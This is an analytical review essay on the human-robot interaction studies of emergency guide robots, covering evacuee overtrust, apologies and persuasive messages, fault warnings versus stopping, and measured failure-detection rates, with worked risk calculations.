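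In the theory, a robot can also raise a false alarm by wrongly predicting that it will fall short of what people expect. If it lowers expectations and then performs well, it may reduce trust over time. De Visser and colleagues see some benefit in this, since a false alarm may prompt an operator to give the robot more guidance, but an evacuee cannot do that. Trust would decline mainly among staff and residents who meet the robot in repeated fire drills, and who might learn to ignore its warnings before it gives a correct one.

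De Visser and colleagues propose that dampening has benefits, but leave this for others to test experimentally. Later, in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied robots that fail repeatedly while working with people. They found that the type and order of failures and the robot's awareness of them all shape how people see the robot. That finding concerns perceptions in collaborative work, and Wang's results show how far people's stated opinions can differ from their behavior.

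### How an evacuee differs from an operator

The main objection to using this evidence is that the participants were much better placed to judge the robot's reports than an evacuee would be. Operators in the driving experiments could change how much control the robot had. The military students each made 120 decisions, met 24 wrong assessments, and learned after every building whether the robot had been right. Wang and colleagues suggest that people could develop their own rule from such experience, such as ignoring the robot when its confidence is below 75 per cent. An evacuee hears "70 per cent" once, has never seen how often the robot is right at that level of confidence, and must choose a corridor within seconds.

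The objection applies less to the scout-robot experiments than to the driving ones. Wang's participants never drove the robot. Like evacuees, they decided whether to act on a recommendation from a machine they could not correct. The stakes were also similar. In the second experiment, using protective gear took 40 seconds in all and an injury lost participants three minutes, so wearing the gear saved time on average whenever the chance of danger was above about 22 per cent. The corresponding threshold in the evacuation game is 25 per cent.

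In the game, however, participants had a much better alternative to relying on the robot, because they always had the gear and it always worked. Someone who leaves a guide robot may have to search for an exit through smoke and may not find one. Participants could also try out a rule and get it wrong, because a mistake set them back by only three minutes.

Supporters of fault signals can reply that designers can make in advance many of the judgments that operators learn to make. The robot could apply a confidence threshold itself and say "This route may be blocked. Use the stairs behind you," instead of giving a percentage for the evacuee to interpret. Evacuees would then need no experience of the robot's past accuracy, and they would know what to do instead. The difficulty would shift to the designer, who would have to choose one threshold for people in very different positions.

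Supporters might add that a signal is more valuable to an inexperienced evacuee, who has little else to go on. Some evidence suggests that people don't need long experience to respond to one. After the first of the eight missions, the military students who had heard confidence statements gave the robot an average trust score of 5.00, against 2.91 among those who had not. But in that experiment trust ratings moved in the opposite direction to following, and even the first mission included fifteen decisions with feedback on each.

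Desai and colleagues found that operators tie trust to their own actions, which could make a late warning less effective. If people infer their trust from having followed a robot, as Wagner suspects, an evacuee who has already walked behind one for a minute has a reason to keep trusting it that a fault signal does not address. A warning before the evacuee starts walking would avoid this problem, but only for faults the robot can detect by then.

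Experiments with simulated evacuations come closer to an evacuee's position. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way through a virtual maze and let them choose more than once whether to use a robot as a guide. People could therefore act on a failure they had just seen, a chance they would not get in a real fire.

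*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes a simulated office evacuation in which the robot itself spoke about its failure. To regain people's trust, it apologised for an earlier mistake, promised to do better or gave them further reasons to trust it. No robot in that simulation or in the staged fire told evacuees that the route it was showing them at that moment was wrong. The claim that people would abandon the route on hearing this therefore rests on the screen-based studies of soldiers' tasks, not on any evacuation described here.

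## The case that a robot's words make people follow it more

A robot that speaks to an evacuee is usually asking for something as well as giving information, and people often grant requests without thinking much about the reason. If evacuees respond to guide robots this way, an admission such as "I got lost earlier" could make more of them follow the robot, even though supporters of fault signals expect people to treat such a message as information about the robot. A reason with no content could have the same effect. Nayyar and colleagues add that a robot able to explain itself may seem more human, which could lead people to credit it with abilities it lacks.

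Most of the evidence comes from evacuations simulated on a screen, where the robot's words appeared as text. The underlying idea comes from an earlier experiment at a photocopier.

### Reasons with no content

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether people attend to the meaning of a request before they comply with it. In one of their three field experiments, researchers asked people at a university copier to let them go first. Some gave no reason, some said that they were in a rush, and some said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copier. The news site Silicon Canals gives these agreement rates for the 120 adults involved:

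| Reason given | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| In a rush | 94% | 42% |

A favour was small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the person already there. The placebic explanation worked about as well as the real one for small favours, but made no difference for big ones.

The result is shakier than its fame suggests. Across small and big favours combined, the placebic explanation raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11, a difference that could easily be chance, according to *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The 33-point gap for small favours is more impressive, and Langer and her co-authors had planned to vary how much effort a request demanded. But if the finding rests on that gap,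 the placebic effect holds only for requests that take little effort.

It is unclear whether people in an evacuation would notice that a robot's explanation is empty. Following a robot takes no more effort than following a sign, but the evacuee's life may depend on the choice, and the copier experiment suggests that people who have more to lose will notice an empty reason. But people in an emergency attend to fewer cues and may act more automatically. Nayyar and colleagues predict that placebic explanations will have more influence in a real evacuation than in a simulated one, but they did not test this.

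### Four invitations from a robot that had taken a bad route

Nayyar and colleagues adapted Langer's wording for a simulated guide robot. They recruited 240 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 60 to each of four messages. They later discarded two because of problems with the simulation.

Each participant moved a character through a virtual office behind a robot that was supposed to lead them to a meeting room. On the way, the robot drove in a figure of eight around some cubicles, guidance that 64 per cent of people in pilot studies rated as bad. After the participant had answered two questions in the meeting room, an emergency was announced on the screen and a timer began to count down. The robot waited at the door and pointed to an exit on the right, while a crowd of animated figures ran towards an equally distant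 exit on the left. The team counted participants as following the robot if they ended up in the corridor that led to its exit.

All four messages began with "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three then gave a reason. The team compared people who saw a message with a group from an earlier experiment that had seen none.

| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message (earlier experiment) | 11.86% |
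| Request only | 22.03% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25.00% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 31.67% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44.07% |

The share rose at every step, but only three differences were statistically significant. The emergency-robot and closest-exit messages both drew more people than no message, and the closest-exit message also drew more than the bare request. Five groups allow ten comparisons, so a few might look significant by chance. Under a strict correction, which would require a p-value below 0.005, only the difference between the closest-exit message and no message (p = 0.00035) is significant.

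The placebic explanation was not significantly better than either the bare request or silence. Of the 60 people who heard "because I am a robot", 15 followed the robot, compared with 13 of the 59 who heard the bare request. This gap of 3 percentage points has a standard error of about 8, so the true effect of the empty reason could be anywhere from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 18. Nayyar and colleagues state in their abstract that explanations increase following even when they are uninformative. Their conclusion is more careful and leaves the matter to future research because the difference was not significant.

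The comparison with silence is also weaker because the no-message group came from an earlier study, so the team did not randomly assign people to silence or speech. The two studies used the same virtual building, robot and crowd, but people who sign up for online tasks at different times may differ. The later study also asked participants for their favourite colour before the emergency, as an attention check. These differences probably cannot explain the rise from 12 to 44 per cent, but they could explain part of the smaller rise to 22 per cent for the bare request.

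In the most effective message, the robot falsely claimed to know the closest exit. The two exits were equally distant, and participants had no way to check before choosing. A real robot with an out-of-date map could make the same claim by mistake. Because it would display the message whether its map was right or wrong, evacuees could not use the message to judge the chance of bad guidance, yet it might still persuade about 32 more in every 100 to follow.

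In the evacuation game, each extra follower gains 5 points if the robot is right and loses 15 if it is wrong. If the robot is wrong one time in ten, the 32 extra followers gain an average of 96 points in total. If it is wrong half the time, they lose an average of 160. Persuasive speech therefore helps evacuees if the robot is reliable but harms them if it is not, and they cannot tell which is the case.

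Participants' own accounts again differed from their movements. Across the four messages, 47 per cent said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance once the emergency began, but only about 31 per cent ended up in its corridor. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds.

### A longer explanation

A second experiment tested whether a fuller explanation would persuade more people. It compared the closest-exit message with a much longer one, in which the robot reported an emergency elsewhere in the building and claimed to know where it was happening. The robot also said it had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find the nearest unblocked one. Of the 116 people whose results the team kept, 42.37 per cent followed the robot with the short message and 38.60 per cent with the long one, a difference that was not significant.

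Almost the same share of people followed the robot after the short message as in the first experiment, which makes this a useful replication. The result also suggests that describing the robot's abilities in more detail adds little once the robot has claimed to know the way.

The long message did slow people down, by 7.47 seconds on average. Nayyar and colleagues call this delay significant, but their reported figures, t(29) = 2.04 and p = 0.004, are inconsistent. With 29 degrees of freedom, a t-value of 2.04 gives a p-value of about 0.05, and a p-value of 0.004 would need a t-value of about 3.1. Since 2.04 is almost exactly the usual cut-off for significance, they may have printed the cut-off instead of the result. It is also hard to reconcile 29 degrees of freedom with 116 participants. The delay is plausible, because people need time to read, but the evidence for its size is weak.

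A detailed fault report would cost evacuees time in the same way.

### A crowd running the other way

The messages had to compete with a strong influence. The no-message group came from Nayyar and Wagner's *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019), an online experiment with 480 people in which no robot displayed a message. The experiment varied whether the robot had made a mistake, whether a crowd ran the other way, and whether one robot shepherded the participant or several stood at junctions and pointed. The table gives the share of people who followed the robots' directions.

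| Robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherding, efficient first trip | 75.00% | 45.00% |
| Shepherding, bad first trip | 60.00% | 11.86% |
| Pointing, efficient first trip | 26.67% | 1.67% |
| Pointing, bad first trip | 18.64% | 3.33% |

The crowd drew people away from the robot in every condition. Of those who had seen the shepherding robot make its detour, 77.97 per cent ran with the crowd. Nayyar and Wagner did not test the crowd's effect for significance because they thought the crowd gave participants information the other groups lacked. But a fall from 60 to 12 per cent is far too large to be chance in groups of this size.

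When the robot had made a bad first trip, the crowd reduced the share of people who followed it by 48 points, while the best message raised that share by 32 points. With the closest-exit message, participants divided almost evenly between the robot and the crowd, but fewer people followed the talking robot than had followed a silent one when there was no crowd. The percentages in the explanation experiment therefore measure how well words draw people away from a crowd, not how much the same words would add when an evacuee is alone with the robot, as participants were in the staged fire.

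A crowd's movement also resembles a warning from bystanders. The animated figures did not tell anyone that the robot was wrong, but their movement showed participants another way out, and most took it. People who have seen a robot fail will apparently stop following it when they can see where else to go. But a crowd can be wrong too. If only the robot has detected that the left exit is blocked, persuasive words might save lives.

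### What the messages asked for

In every message in the explanation experiments, the robot invited people to follow it. It never mentioned its earlier detour, expressed doubt about its route or told anyone to leave. The experiments show that a robot can gain followers by asking for them and claiming to know the way, but not that it would gain them by reporting a fault.

The robot pointed to a usable exit, as in the main study of the staged fire, so following it was not clearly overtrust. The experiments measured persuasion, which can lead an evacuee to make a good choice.

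### Apologies for an earlier mistake

A closer test of the critics' claim would have the robot admit that it had gone wrong. In 2015, Robinette and colleagues ran an online simulation that came close to this. A robot led participants to a meeting room, either directly or after a detour through another room. An alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to find an exit, with no crowd around them. The robot offered to lead them to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

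Among people who saw no message, 71 per cent followed the efficient robot and 24 per cent followed the one that had made a detour. The test statistics reported for the experiment do not match their p-values, but the percentages correspond to 40 of 56 people and 14 of 58, a difference large enough to leave little doubt that the detour had an effect.

Other groups saw the robot take the detour and then display an apology or a promise. Some saw the message on arrival at the meeting room, such as "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here" or "I promise to be a better guide next time." Others saw almost the same words during the emergency, when the robot asked to guide them again. Messages on arrival did not significantly change how many people followed, but messages during the emergency raised following to about the level of the efficient robot. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot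 Apologize?*, put the rates at 40 per cent for an early apology or promise and 79 per cent for a late one.

The critics' best evidence is that three times as many people followed a robot that apologized for its failure as followed a silent robot with the same record. The apology contained no evidence that the robot had improved.

However, the evidence is weaker for apologies than for promises, and only the apology admits an error. The late promise drew significantly more followers than the early one (p = 0.003), but the difference between the late and early apologies was not significant (p = 0.089). A promise to be a better guide "this time" is about the trip ahead, so it gives people who believe it a reason to follow. Robinette and colleagues suspect that this explains the effect of timing, because a promise about "next time" refers to an occasion that may never come.

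An apology for a slow trip is also about a journey that is over, not the route ahead. Other messages the group wrote did name a fault. In his lecture slides, Wagner lists one in which the robot apologises and adds, "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." In another, the robot blames its programmers for a wrong map and claims to have the right one now. These faults would worry an evacuee, but the robot then says they are fixed, so an evacuee who believes it should follow.

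A message could also make people more likely to follow the robot without mentioning its mistake. When the robot displayed "This exit is closer" during the emergency, significantly more people followed it than followed the silent robot, even though the claim was not strictly true. An empty speech bubble shown at the same moment did not significantly increase the number who followed (p = 0.110). Robinette and colleagues conclude that the content of the message mattered, and that the effect did not come simply from drawing attention to the robot. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that almost any words would make people follow the robot.

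### How long the words last

Nayyar and Wagner repeated the timing experiment in 2018 to find out why late messages worked better. They recruited 558 people online and again had the robot make a mistake on its first trip, then varied when its message appeared and for how long. In some conditions they shortened the survey between the mistake and the alarm, and in others they replaced the emergency with a request to leave the building.

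| Message and setting | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| After the mistake | 22.58% |
| After the mistake, shorter survey | 33.33% |
| During the emergency | 69.69% |
| During the emergency, shown for 5 seconds | 67.74% |
| During the emergency, shown for 3 seconds | 53.33% |
| During the emergency, shorter survey | 58.33% |
| After the mistake, no emergency | 41.66% |
| On leaving the room, no emergency | 50.00% |

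The main result held up, with 22.58 per cent of people following the robot after the early message and 69.69 per cent after the late one. The early figure is very close to the 24 per cent who followed a silent robot with a bad record in 2015, so an early admission seems to have had almost no effect on whether people followed the robot.

Nayyar and Wagner also draw conclusions that the data support less well. They argue that people must read and absorb a message for it to work, since fewer people followed when it disappeared after 3 seconds, but that drop was 16 points with a standard error of about 12. They also suggest that memories of the mistake and of the message fade, but neither effect of the shorter survey was significant. When there was no emergency, people followed about half the time regardless of when the message appeared, so the timing effect may depend on the pressure to get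 out.

These rates exclude many participants. Nayyar and Wagner excluded 234 people who could not say afterwards which message the robot had displayed, and Robinette and colleagues had excluded 29 per cent of theirs for the same reason. This makes sense for studying how a message affects someone who has read it. But in a building, people who missed the message would also have to choose an exit, so its average effect would probably be smaller.

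In the staged fire, all 26 people in the main study followed a silent robot, so no message could have raised the number. In the 2015 simulation, by contrast, most people abandoned a robot with a bad record unless something changed their minds. So the finding that words increase following comes from settings where people were already wary. If evacuees in real buildings behave like those in the staged fire, persuasive speech would add little to their existing overtrust.

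### Doubt and explanation outside emergencies

Like an apology, a robot's display of confidence in its current guidance might make people more willing to agree with it. In *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility* (Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2013), 38 students read short puzzles to a humanoid robot through a tablet. One puzzle was that regular aerobic exercise strengthens James's heart, but his heart had not become stronger. The robot then offered an explanation, such as that James had a heart defect. For half the students, it looked and sounded confident, with remarks such as "That's easy." For the other half, it furrowed its brow and said things like "Huh, I don't know for sure."

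Students accepted 75 per cent of the unsure robot's explanations and 63 per cent of the confident robot's. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that listeners took hesitation as a sign that the robot had thought harder. In a second experiment with 45 students, the effect appeared again for explanations but not for logical deductions.

An evacuee who hears a robot hesitate before recommending a corridor might draw the same conclusion. But students risked nothing by agreeing with a robot about James's heart, and the difference in the first experiment only just reached significance on a one-sided test. The robot was also either confident or unsure throughout, so students couldn't use its manner to tell its good explanations from its bad ones. The robots that stated their confidence to military students gave different figures for different buildings, and those students learned to reject many of the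 wrong recommendations. A guide robot that sounded equally unsure about every corridor would be more like the robot with the furrowed brow, and might lead people to agree with it without giving them any reason to.

Explanations can also affect how closely people watch a robot. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, asked 60 people to play a video game while supervising a small robot that drove across a tabletop map. Participants had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square. The experimenter told half of them that the robot's program was meant to avoid those squares. The robot itself gave no explanation, and there was no emergency.

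On the first two of three maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more game keys and lost the game less often, which suggests they were paying less attention to the robot. By the third map the difference had disappeared, and over the whole experiment the explanation had no significant effect on attention or stated trust. Participants generally reported the robot's errors quickly and accurately with or without the explanation, so the reduced supervision did no measurable harm. The early effect could still matter in an evacuation, though, because an evacuee makes only one trip.

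Rosenthal and Carter also found a little evidence for the other side. Malfunction ratings were generally low, even after an error. But when the robot entered a forbidden square, people who had heard the explanation gave it significantly higher malfunction ratings than participants gave a robot that made no error. Those who had not heard the explanation gave ratings in between. The explanation told people what the robot was supposed to do, which may have helped them recognise an error as a failure. A guide robot that announced "I will lead you to a door with a green sign" might similarly help evacuees catch its mistakes.

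### The reply from defenders of warnings

Defenders of warnings can accept nearly all of these findings. If the critics are right that a robot's speech works because people comply with requests, then people should also tend to comply with "Do not follow me. Use the exit behind you," and a clear warning should reduce following. It would increase following only if people responded to the sound of a request and ignored its content, and the simulations give little support to that idea. An empty speech bubble did not significantly raise following, a placebic explanation added almost nothing to a bare request, and the most specific claim drew the most people.

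The robot's apologies and promises worked best when the evacuee was about to choose, so a fault signal might be most effective at that moment too. Of the 149 people in the 2015 experiment who did not follow the simulated robot, 126 went to the nearby marked exit and only five failed to get out. Those people could see an exit sign, however. In thick smoke, a warning would also have to direct people to an exit.

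The reply does not cover every message that a designer might consider honest. In the simulations, a robot that apologized for having been lost and then offered to lead the way won back most of the evacuees who would otherwise have left. "I fixed my camera", which could be mistaken, and "I am not certain, but please come this way" may have the same effect. A designer who wants an admission to send people away would have to make the robot stop inviting them to follow.

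## The case for a robot that stops guiding instead of warning

A robot can stop guiding by lowering its arms, switching off its lights and moving aside, leaving people to follow the exit signs and staff. Evacuees may ignore or misread a warning from a robot that keeps leading, but a robot that has stopped guiding gives them no route to follow. Stopping movement alone is not enough, since in the staged fire of 2016 nine of the ten people whose robot had broken down or become immobilised still went where it pointed.

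### From active guidance to passive safety

Zhou and colleagues go further than asking a doubtful robot to stop. They want robots in an emergency to be passively safe instead of acting as authoritative guides, staying out of people's way and disturbing them as little as possible, physically and psychologically. This would apply to any service robot that was in a corridor when the alarm sounded.

The industry usually has robots freeze when they meet a crowd, but several frozen robots in a narrow corridor become obstacles. Zhou and colleagues tested alternatives in a computer game with 56 people. Each person evacuated a virtual hotel alone through a 2.2-metre-wide corridor containing four robots, whose behaviour changed between trials. Participants then ranked the behaviours from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

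| What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pulled over to the side, or into a niche if there was one | 1.29 |
| Moved along the walls with the flow of people | 2.25 |
| Froze | 2.91 |
| Drove down the middle by the shortest path | 3.55 |

For half the participants, the corridor had niches in its walls. When the robots used the niches, people's closest distance to a robot averaged 1.66 metres, compared with 0.81 metres in the plain corridor. The ranking suggests that an uncertain guide robot should move aside instead of stopping where it is. Moving along with the evacuees ranked second, but they could easily mistake this for more guidance if the robot had been leading them.

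None of these robots was guiding anyone, so the experiment shows how people prefer a robot to get out of their way but not where they go when a robot stops guiding them. Most participants were students or other young adults, and nobody had to pass the robots in a crowd.

Wagner's first design principle for guide robots, "Do no harm", supports stopping. It forbids a robot to direct people towards danger by mistake, block their way or delay them, and he would prefer no evacuation robots to ones that may add to the risk. He aims the principle at the premature use of untested machines, but it extends naturally to a robot that detects signs its route is wrong, because its developers can no longer reasonably guarantee that following the robot is harmless. Wagner also thinks it is probably unethical in general for a robot to gain compliance through deception, and a robot that kept its beacon lit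 and its arms pointing after detecting a fault would come close to that.

But a robot that stops guiding can lead to deaths if people needed its help to find the exit. Whether stopping does more good than harm depends on how often the robot is wrong, how well it detects its errors and how well people manage without it.

### Silence, warning and stopping compared

In an invented example, a robot guides one evacuee in each of 1,000 emergencies. Its route is wrong in 100 of them. It flags a fault in 80 of those 100 cases and, by mistake, in 45 (5 per cent) of the 900 cases where its route is right. Everyone follows the robot until it flags a fault. People who follow it get out only if its route is right, and people who leave it find a safe way out 70 per cent of the time.

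If the robot stays silent about its doubts, 900 people get out, or 90 per cent.

If the robot warns people, nothing changes in the 875 cases without a flag, where 855 people get out by following it. In the 125 flagged cases, 45 would get out by following the robot and 87.5 by leaving it. If everyone heeded the warning, 42.5 more people per 1,000 would get out. The share who get out therefore rises from 90 per cent if nobody heeds the warning to 94.25 per cent if everyone does, in proportion to the share who heed it.

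If the robot stops instead, everyone in the flagged cases has to leave it. The total is 855 plus 87.5, or 94.25 per cent.

| Policy | Safe without a flag (875 cases) | Safe after a flag (125 cases) | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 855 | 45 | 90% |
| Warn, half heed | 855 | 66.25 | 92.1% |
| Warn, all heed | 855 | 87.5 | 94.25% |
| Stop, all leave | 855 | 87.5 | 94.25% |

Wagner, Robinette and Howard calculate risk by multiplying a loss by its probability, and their formula shows why for a single evacuee. In the evacuation game, staying in the disaster area loses 20 points. Before any flag, following the robot has a risk of 0.10 × 20 = 2 points and leaving it has a risk of 0.30 × 20 = 6, so she should follow. After a flag, the robot is wrong in 80 cases out of 125, or 64 per cent. The risk of following rises to 0.64 × 20 = 12.8 points, while the risk of leaving is still 6,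 so she should leave.

On these numbers, stopping is at least as good as warning, and better whenever some people ignore the warning. But the 94.25 per cent for stopping assumes that nobody waits beside the stopped robot for it to start again. In the dark-room condition of the staged fire, two of the six people waited beside their robot. If a third of evacuees did the same beside a stopped robot and never got out, stopping would save 91.3 per cent, about as many as a warning that 31 per cent of people heeded. Six people are far too few to estimate how many would wait, and their robot was still pointing, but the comparison shows that stopping also depends on people responding as intended.

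### When leaving the robot is the worse choice

The result changes if the robot flags a fault in 30 per cent of the cases where its route is right, instead of 5 per cent. It then raises 270 false alarms and 80 correct ones, so its route is right in 270 of the 350 flagged cases, or 77 per cent. Following the robot after a flag carries a risk of 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 points, less than the 6 points for leaving.

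Of the 650 people who get no flag, 630 get out. If the other 350 all stop following the robot after a flag, 70 per cent of them, or 245, get out. The total is 87.5 per cent whether the robot stops guiding or everyone heeds its warning, which is lower than if it never raised a flag. In this case, each person who ignores the warning raises the total.

The rule is that a warning helps an evacuee only if her own chance of finding a safe way out exceeds the robot's chance of being right once it has flagged a fault. If p is the chance that the robot is wrong, d the share of wrong cases it flags and f the share of right cases it flags, then

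chance that the robot is right after a flag = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp]

The break-even false-alarm rate is 36 per cent (0.045 ÷ 0.125) with the first set of numbers and 77 per cent (0.27 ÷ 0.35) with the second. For evacuees with a 70 per cent chance on their own, it is about 21 per cent.

The formula also implies that a more reliable robot needs a better detector, because otherwise most of its alarms will be false. If the robot were wrong in only 2 per cent of emergencies and still raised false alarms in 5 per cent of those where it was right, it would be right about 75 per cent of the time after an alarm, and the same evacuees would do better to ignore the alarm.

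Following a robot that has signalled uncertainty is therefore not always overtrust, because for some people it is still the best guide available. A hotel guest in thick smoke may have only a 30 per cent chance of finding a way out alone. Even if the robot gives few false alarms, following it after a warning gives her a 36 per cent chance, so a robot that stopped guiding would take away her better option.

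Stopping makes that choice for the evacuee instead of leaving it to her, as a warning does. Suppose half the evacuees resemble this guest and the other half have a 70 per cent chance of escaping alone. With the original false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, stopping saves 91.75 per cent of all evacuees. Even if everyone without a good alternative rightly stays with the robot, a warning does better only if more than about 82 per cent of those with one heed it. Stopping is cruder, but it could still save more people if they respond poorly to warnings.

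Directing people to another exit when the robot stops may matter more than improving its detector. In the original example, if lit signs or a member of staff raised the chance of getting out without the robot from 70 to 90 per cent, stopping would save 96.75 per cent of evacuees. Without those signs or staff, a detector that caught every fault, with the same false-alarm rate, would save 95.65 per cent.

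### How well robots detect their own navigation failures

Measured detection rates are mostly worse than the invented ones. The recent measurements come from navigation research without evacuees or smoke. Much of that research used simulated robots that follow written directions, such as "go through the arch beside the bed", in unfamiliar buildings.

*MOON* (2026) describes a detector for such a robot. It uses the directions, recent camera images and the robot's next planned movements, and raises an alarm when it estimates that the robot has strayed from the route. In the R2R-CE set of test trips, it raised an alarm in 56.3 per cent of the trips the robot would have failed and 13.0 per cent of those it would have completed. In the RxR-CE set, the figures were 45.8 and 8.0 per cent.

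Another detector monitors a few attention heads, the components of the robot's control model that weigh its inputs. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) reports that three of them together detected 44.6 per cent of deviations and raised false alarms in 11.7 per cent of normal cases. The table applies these rates to the invented example, where the robot is wrong in 10 per cent of emergencies and evacuees all leave after a flag and then have a 70 per cent chance.

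| Detector | Wrong cases flagged | Right cases flagged | Robot right after a flag | Change from silence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 5% | 36% | +4.25 |
| MOON, R2R-CE | 56.3% | 13.0% | 68% | +0.4 |
| MOON, RxR-CE | 45.8% | 8.0% | 61% | +1.0 |
| Three attention heads | 44.6% | 11.7% | 70% | 0.0 |

Most of the benefit disappears. The comparison is rough, since a guide robot with a map of its building would fail in other ways and might detect its failures more or less often. But it shows that a detector can look useful in its own tests and be nearly useless here. On the R2R-CE trips, where the robot failed about 36 per cent of the time, only 152 of the 527 alarms (29 per cent) fell on trips it would have completed, so an alarm seems a good reason to leave that robot. On a robot that fails one time in ten, the same detector would raise roughly two false alarms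 for every correct one.

False alarms may also be more common in a new building than in the one where designers tuned the detector. MOON's threshold for R2R-CE was meant to interrupt at most 10 per cent of good trips, provided that new trips resembled those used for tuning, but it interrupted 13.0 per cent. Smoke would probably make the mismatch worse.

Robots are much better at detecting obvious failures. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, tested a physical four-legged robot by blacking out its camera, leading it into dead ends, giving it goals it could not reach or putting sudden obstacles in front of it. In 20 trials of each kind of failure, it missed only 10 per cent of the sudden obstacles and detected all the other failures. The robot detects scenes unlike those in its training data, then tries to back up or turn away. If that fails, it stops and asks for human help. This method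 makes a blacked-out camera easy to detect, but it is hard to detect an ordinary-looking corridor that leads to a locked exit, which is the failure a guide robot most needs to detect.

A robot that has lost its position may also need time to recover it. In *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling (2026)*, researchers moved a robot to ten new places in a laboratory and ten in an apartment, and immediately ran a standard map-based program to work out where it was. The program succeeded in seven of the ten laboratory cases and two of the ten apartment cases, and its successful attempts took almost a minute on average. The researchers' own method succeeded every time, taking an average of 12 seconds in the apartment and less than one in the laboratory. With the standard program, a guide robot that stopped to check its position could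 delay people for a minute and still fail to find it.

A robot cannot stop for a fault it has not detected, just as it cannot warn of one. In the original example, the guidance is still wrong in 20 of the 875 cases without a flag. An evacuee who knows how the robot works may reasonably be reassured by its silence, since the chance of bad guidance has fallen from 10 to about 2 per cent. With MOON's R2R-CE rates, however, it would fall only to about 5 per cent. The robot's silence is also no evidence against a fault that it cannot detect, such as an out-of-date map.

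Designers can make a detector more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which concerns robots in general, compares a detector that raises an alarm only when two signals agree with one that needs only one signal. The stricter version still predicted 91 per cent of failures and raised fewer false alarms, but the paper suggests that the more sensitive version may be preferable where failures could endanger people. That advice suits a robot that can simply halt, but in an evacuation a false alarm can also endanger people by sending them away from a good guide.

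### Objections to stopping

The usual objection to a stopped robot is that it gets in the way. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it pull over, which works if there is room and the robot can still move safely. A robot with a failed camera or a jammed wheel may have to stay where it is, and Wagner warns that robots stuck in a building's clutter add to the hazard.

Stopping can also strand people. Wagner describes evacuees who are hiding or too frightened to move without an escort. If the robot stopped, they would lose the only guide they were willing to follow. When robots are posted at junctions and one withdraws, people already heading to it will arrive and get no directions, and the robot before it would have to start sending people another way. Wagner thinks having several robots offers some protection, because an evacuee may notice another one when the nearest has failed.

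Handing over to a person avoids some of this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*AVERT-VLN*, 2026) gave simulated robots a monitor that stops the robot when it seems lost and asks a remote human for directions. The human marks a point in the camera view or gives a turning command, and the robot carries on. The monitor was poor. In a test on 2,190 moments, half of them off route, it detected 63 per cent of the off-route moments, and only 56 per cent of its alarms were correct, which implies that it also raised an alarm in about half of the on-route moments. Even so, human help raised the share of successful trips by 6.8 to 14.5 percentage points in one set of tests and by 2.1 to 8.3 in the other, depending on which of three navigation models controlled the robot.

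False alarms do little harm when a remote helper answers them, because the robot gets a correct instruction and continues. Under the rule, asking is worthwhile even when the robot is probably right, because the helper is so likely to choose well. An evacuee left alone in smoke does not have such a high chance of choosing well. But the robots took longer routes when they had help. On successful trips with one of the navigation models, the shortest route was on average about 41 per cent as long as the route the robot took with help, compared with 94 per cent without help. During a fire, one operator might also have to direct many robots at once, using cameras that show mostly smoke.

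The robot must also alert the staff when it stops, so they know it has handed over to them. Wagner worries that firefighters may come to rely too much on guide robots and feel less urgency to help. If they believe a robot is still leading people out after it has pulled over, those people could end up worse off than if they had a bad guide.

If a robot goes dark and stops moving, someone who has been following it through smoke may think it is waiting, or may lose sight of it and keep walking in the direction it last pointed. To prevent this, the robot would have to announce that it has stopped guiding and name another exit, and evacuees would have to notice and understand the announcement, as they would a warning.

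## Whether a fault signal is noticed and taken to mean "leave"

To leave a faulty robot, an evacuee has to notice its signal, understand that it reports a fault, judge that the fault affects the exit, see another way out and go there. If 80 per cent of those who reach each step complete it, only 33 per cent (0.8⁵) leave the robot.

The case for warnings depends on most people noticing the signal and taking it to mean "leave." Critics of robot speech expect many people to take an admission of a fault as a reason to follow the robot. Others want the robot to stop guiding, in the hope that evacuees won't have to interpret a signal.

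The wording of a signal can reduce the number of steps. Someone who hears "Use the exit behind you" can obey without working out what has gone wrong or whether it matters, which removes two steps. On the same assumption, 51 per cent would then leave. Researchers have studied most of the steps separately, and usually outside emergencies.

### Seeing and hearing the signal

*Assessment of Robot Guidance Modalities Conveying Instructions to Humans in Emergency Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2014) tested which visual forms of guidance people understand. Each of 192 people recruited online watched four short videos of one simulated robot in a hallway, seen from nearby or from a distance, and picked from a list the instruction it seemed to be giving. The robot's actual instructions were to go left, go forward, turn around or stay in place.

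| Simulated robot | Instructions understood |
|---|---|
| Wheeled base only | 28.1% |
| Base with fixed "Emergency Guide Robot" signs | 18.0% |
| Fixed signs and one arm | 59.4% |
| Fixed signs and a tablet showing words and arrows | 60.9% |
| Fixed signs and two arms | 71.1% |
| Fixed signs, two arms and a tablet | 75.8% |

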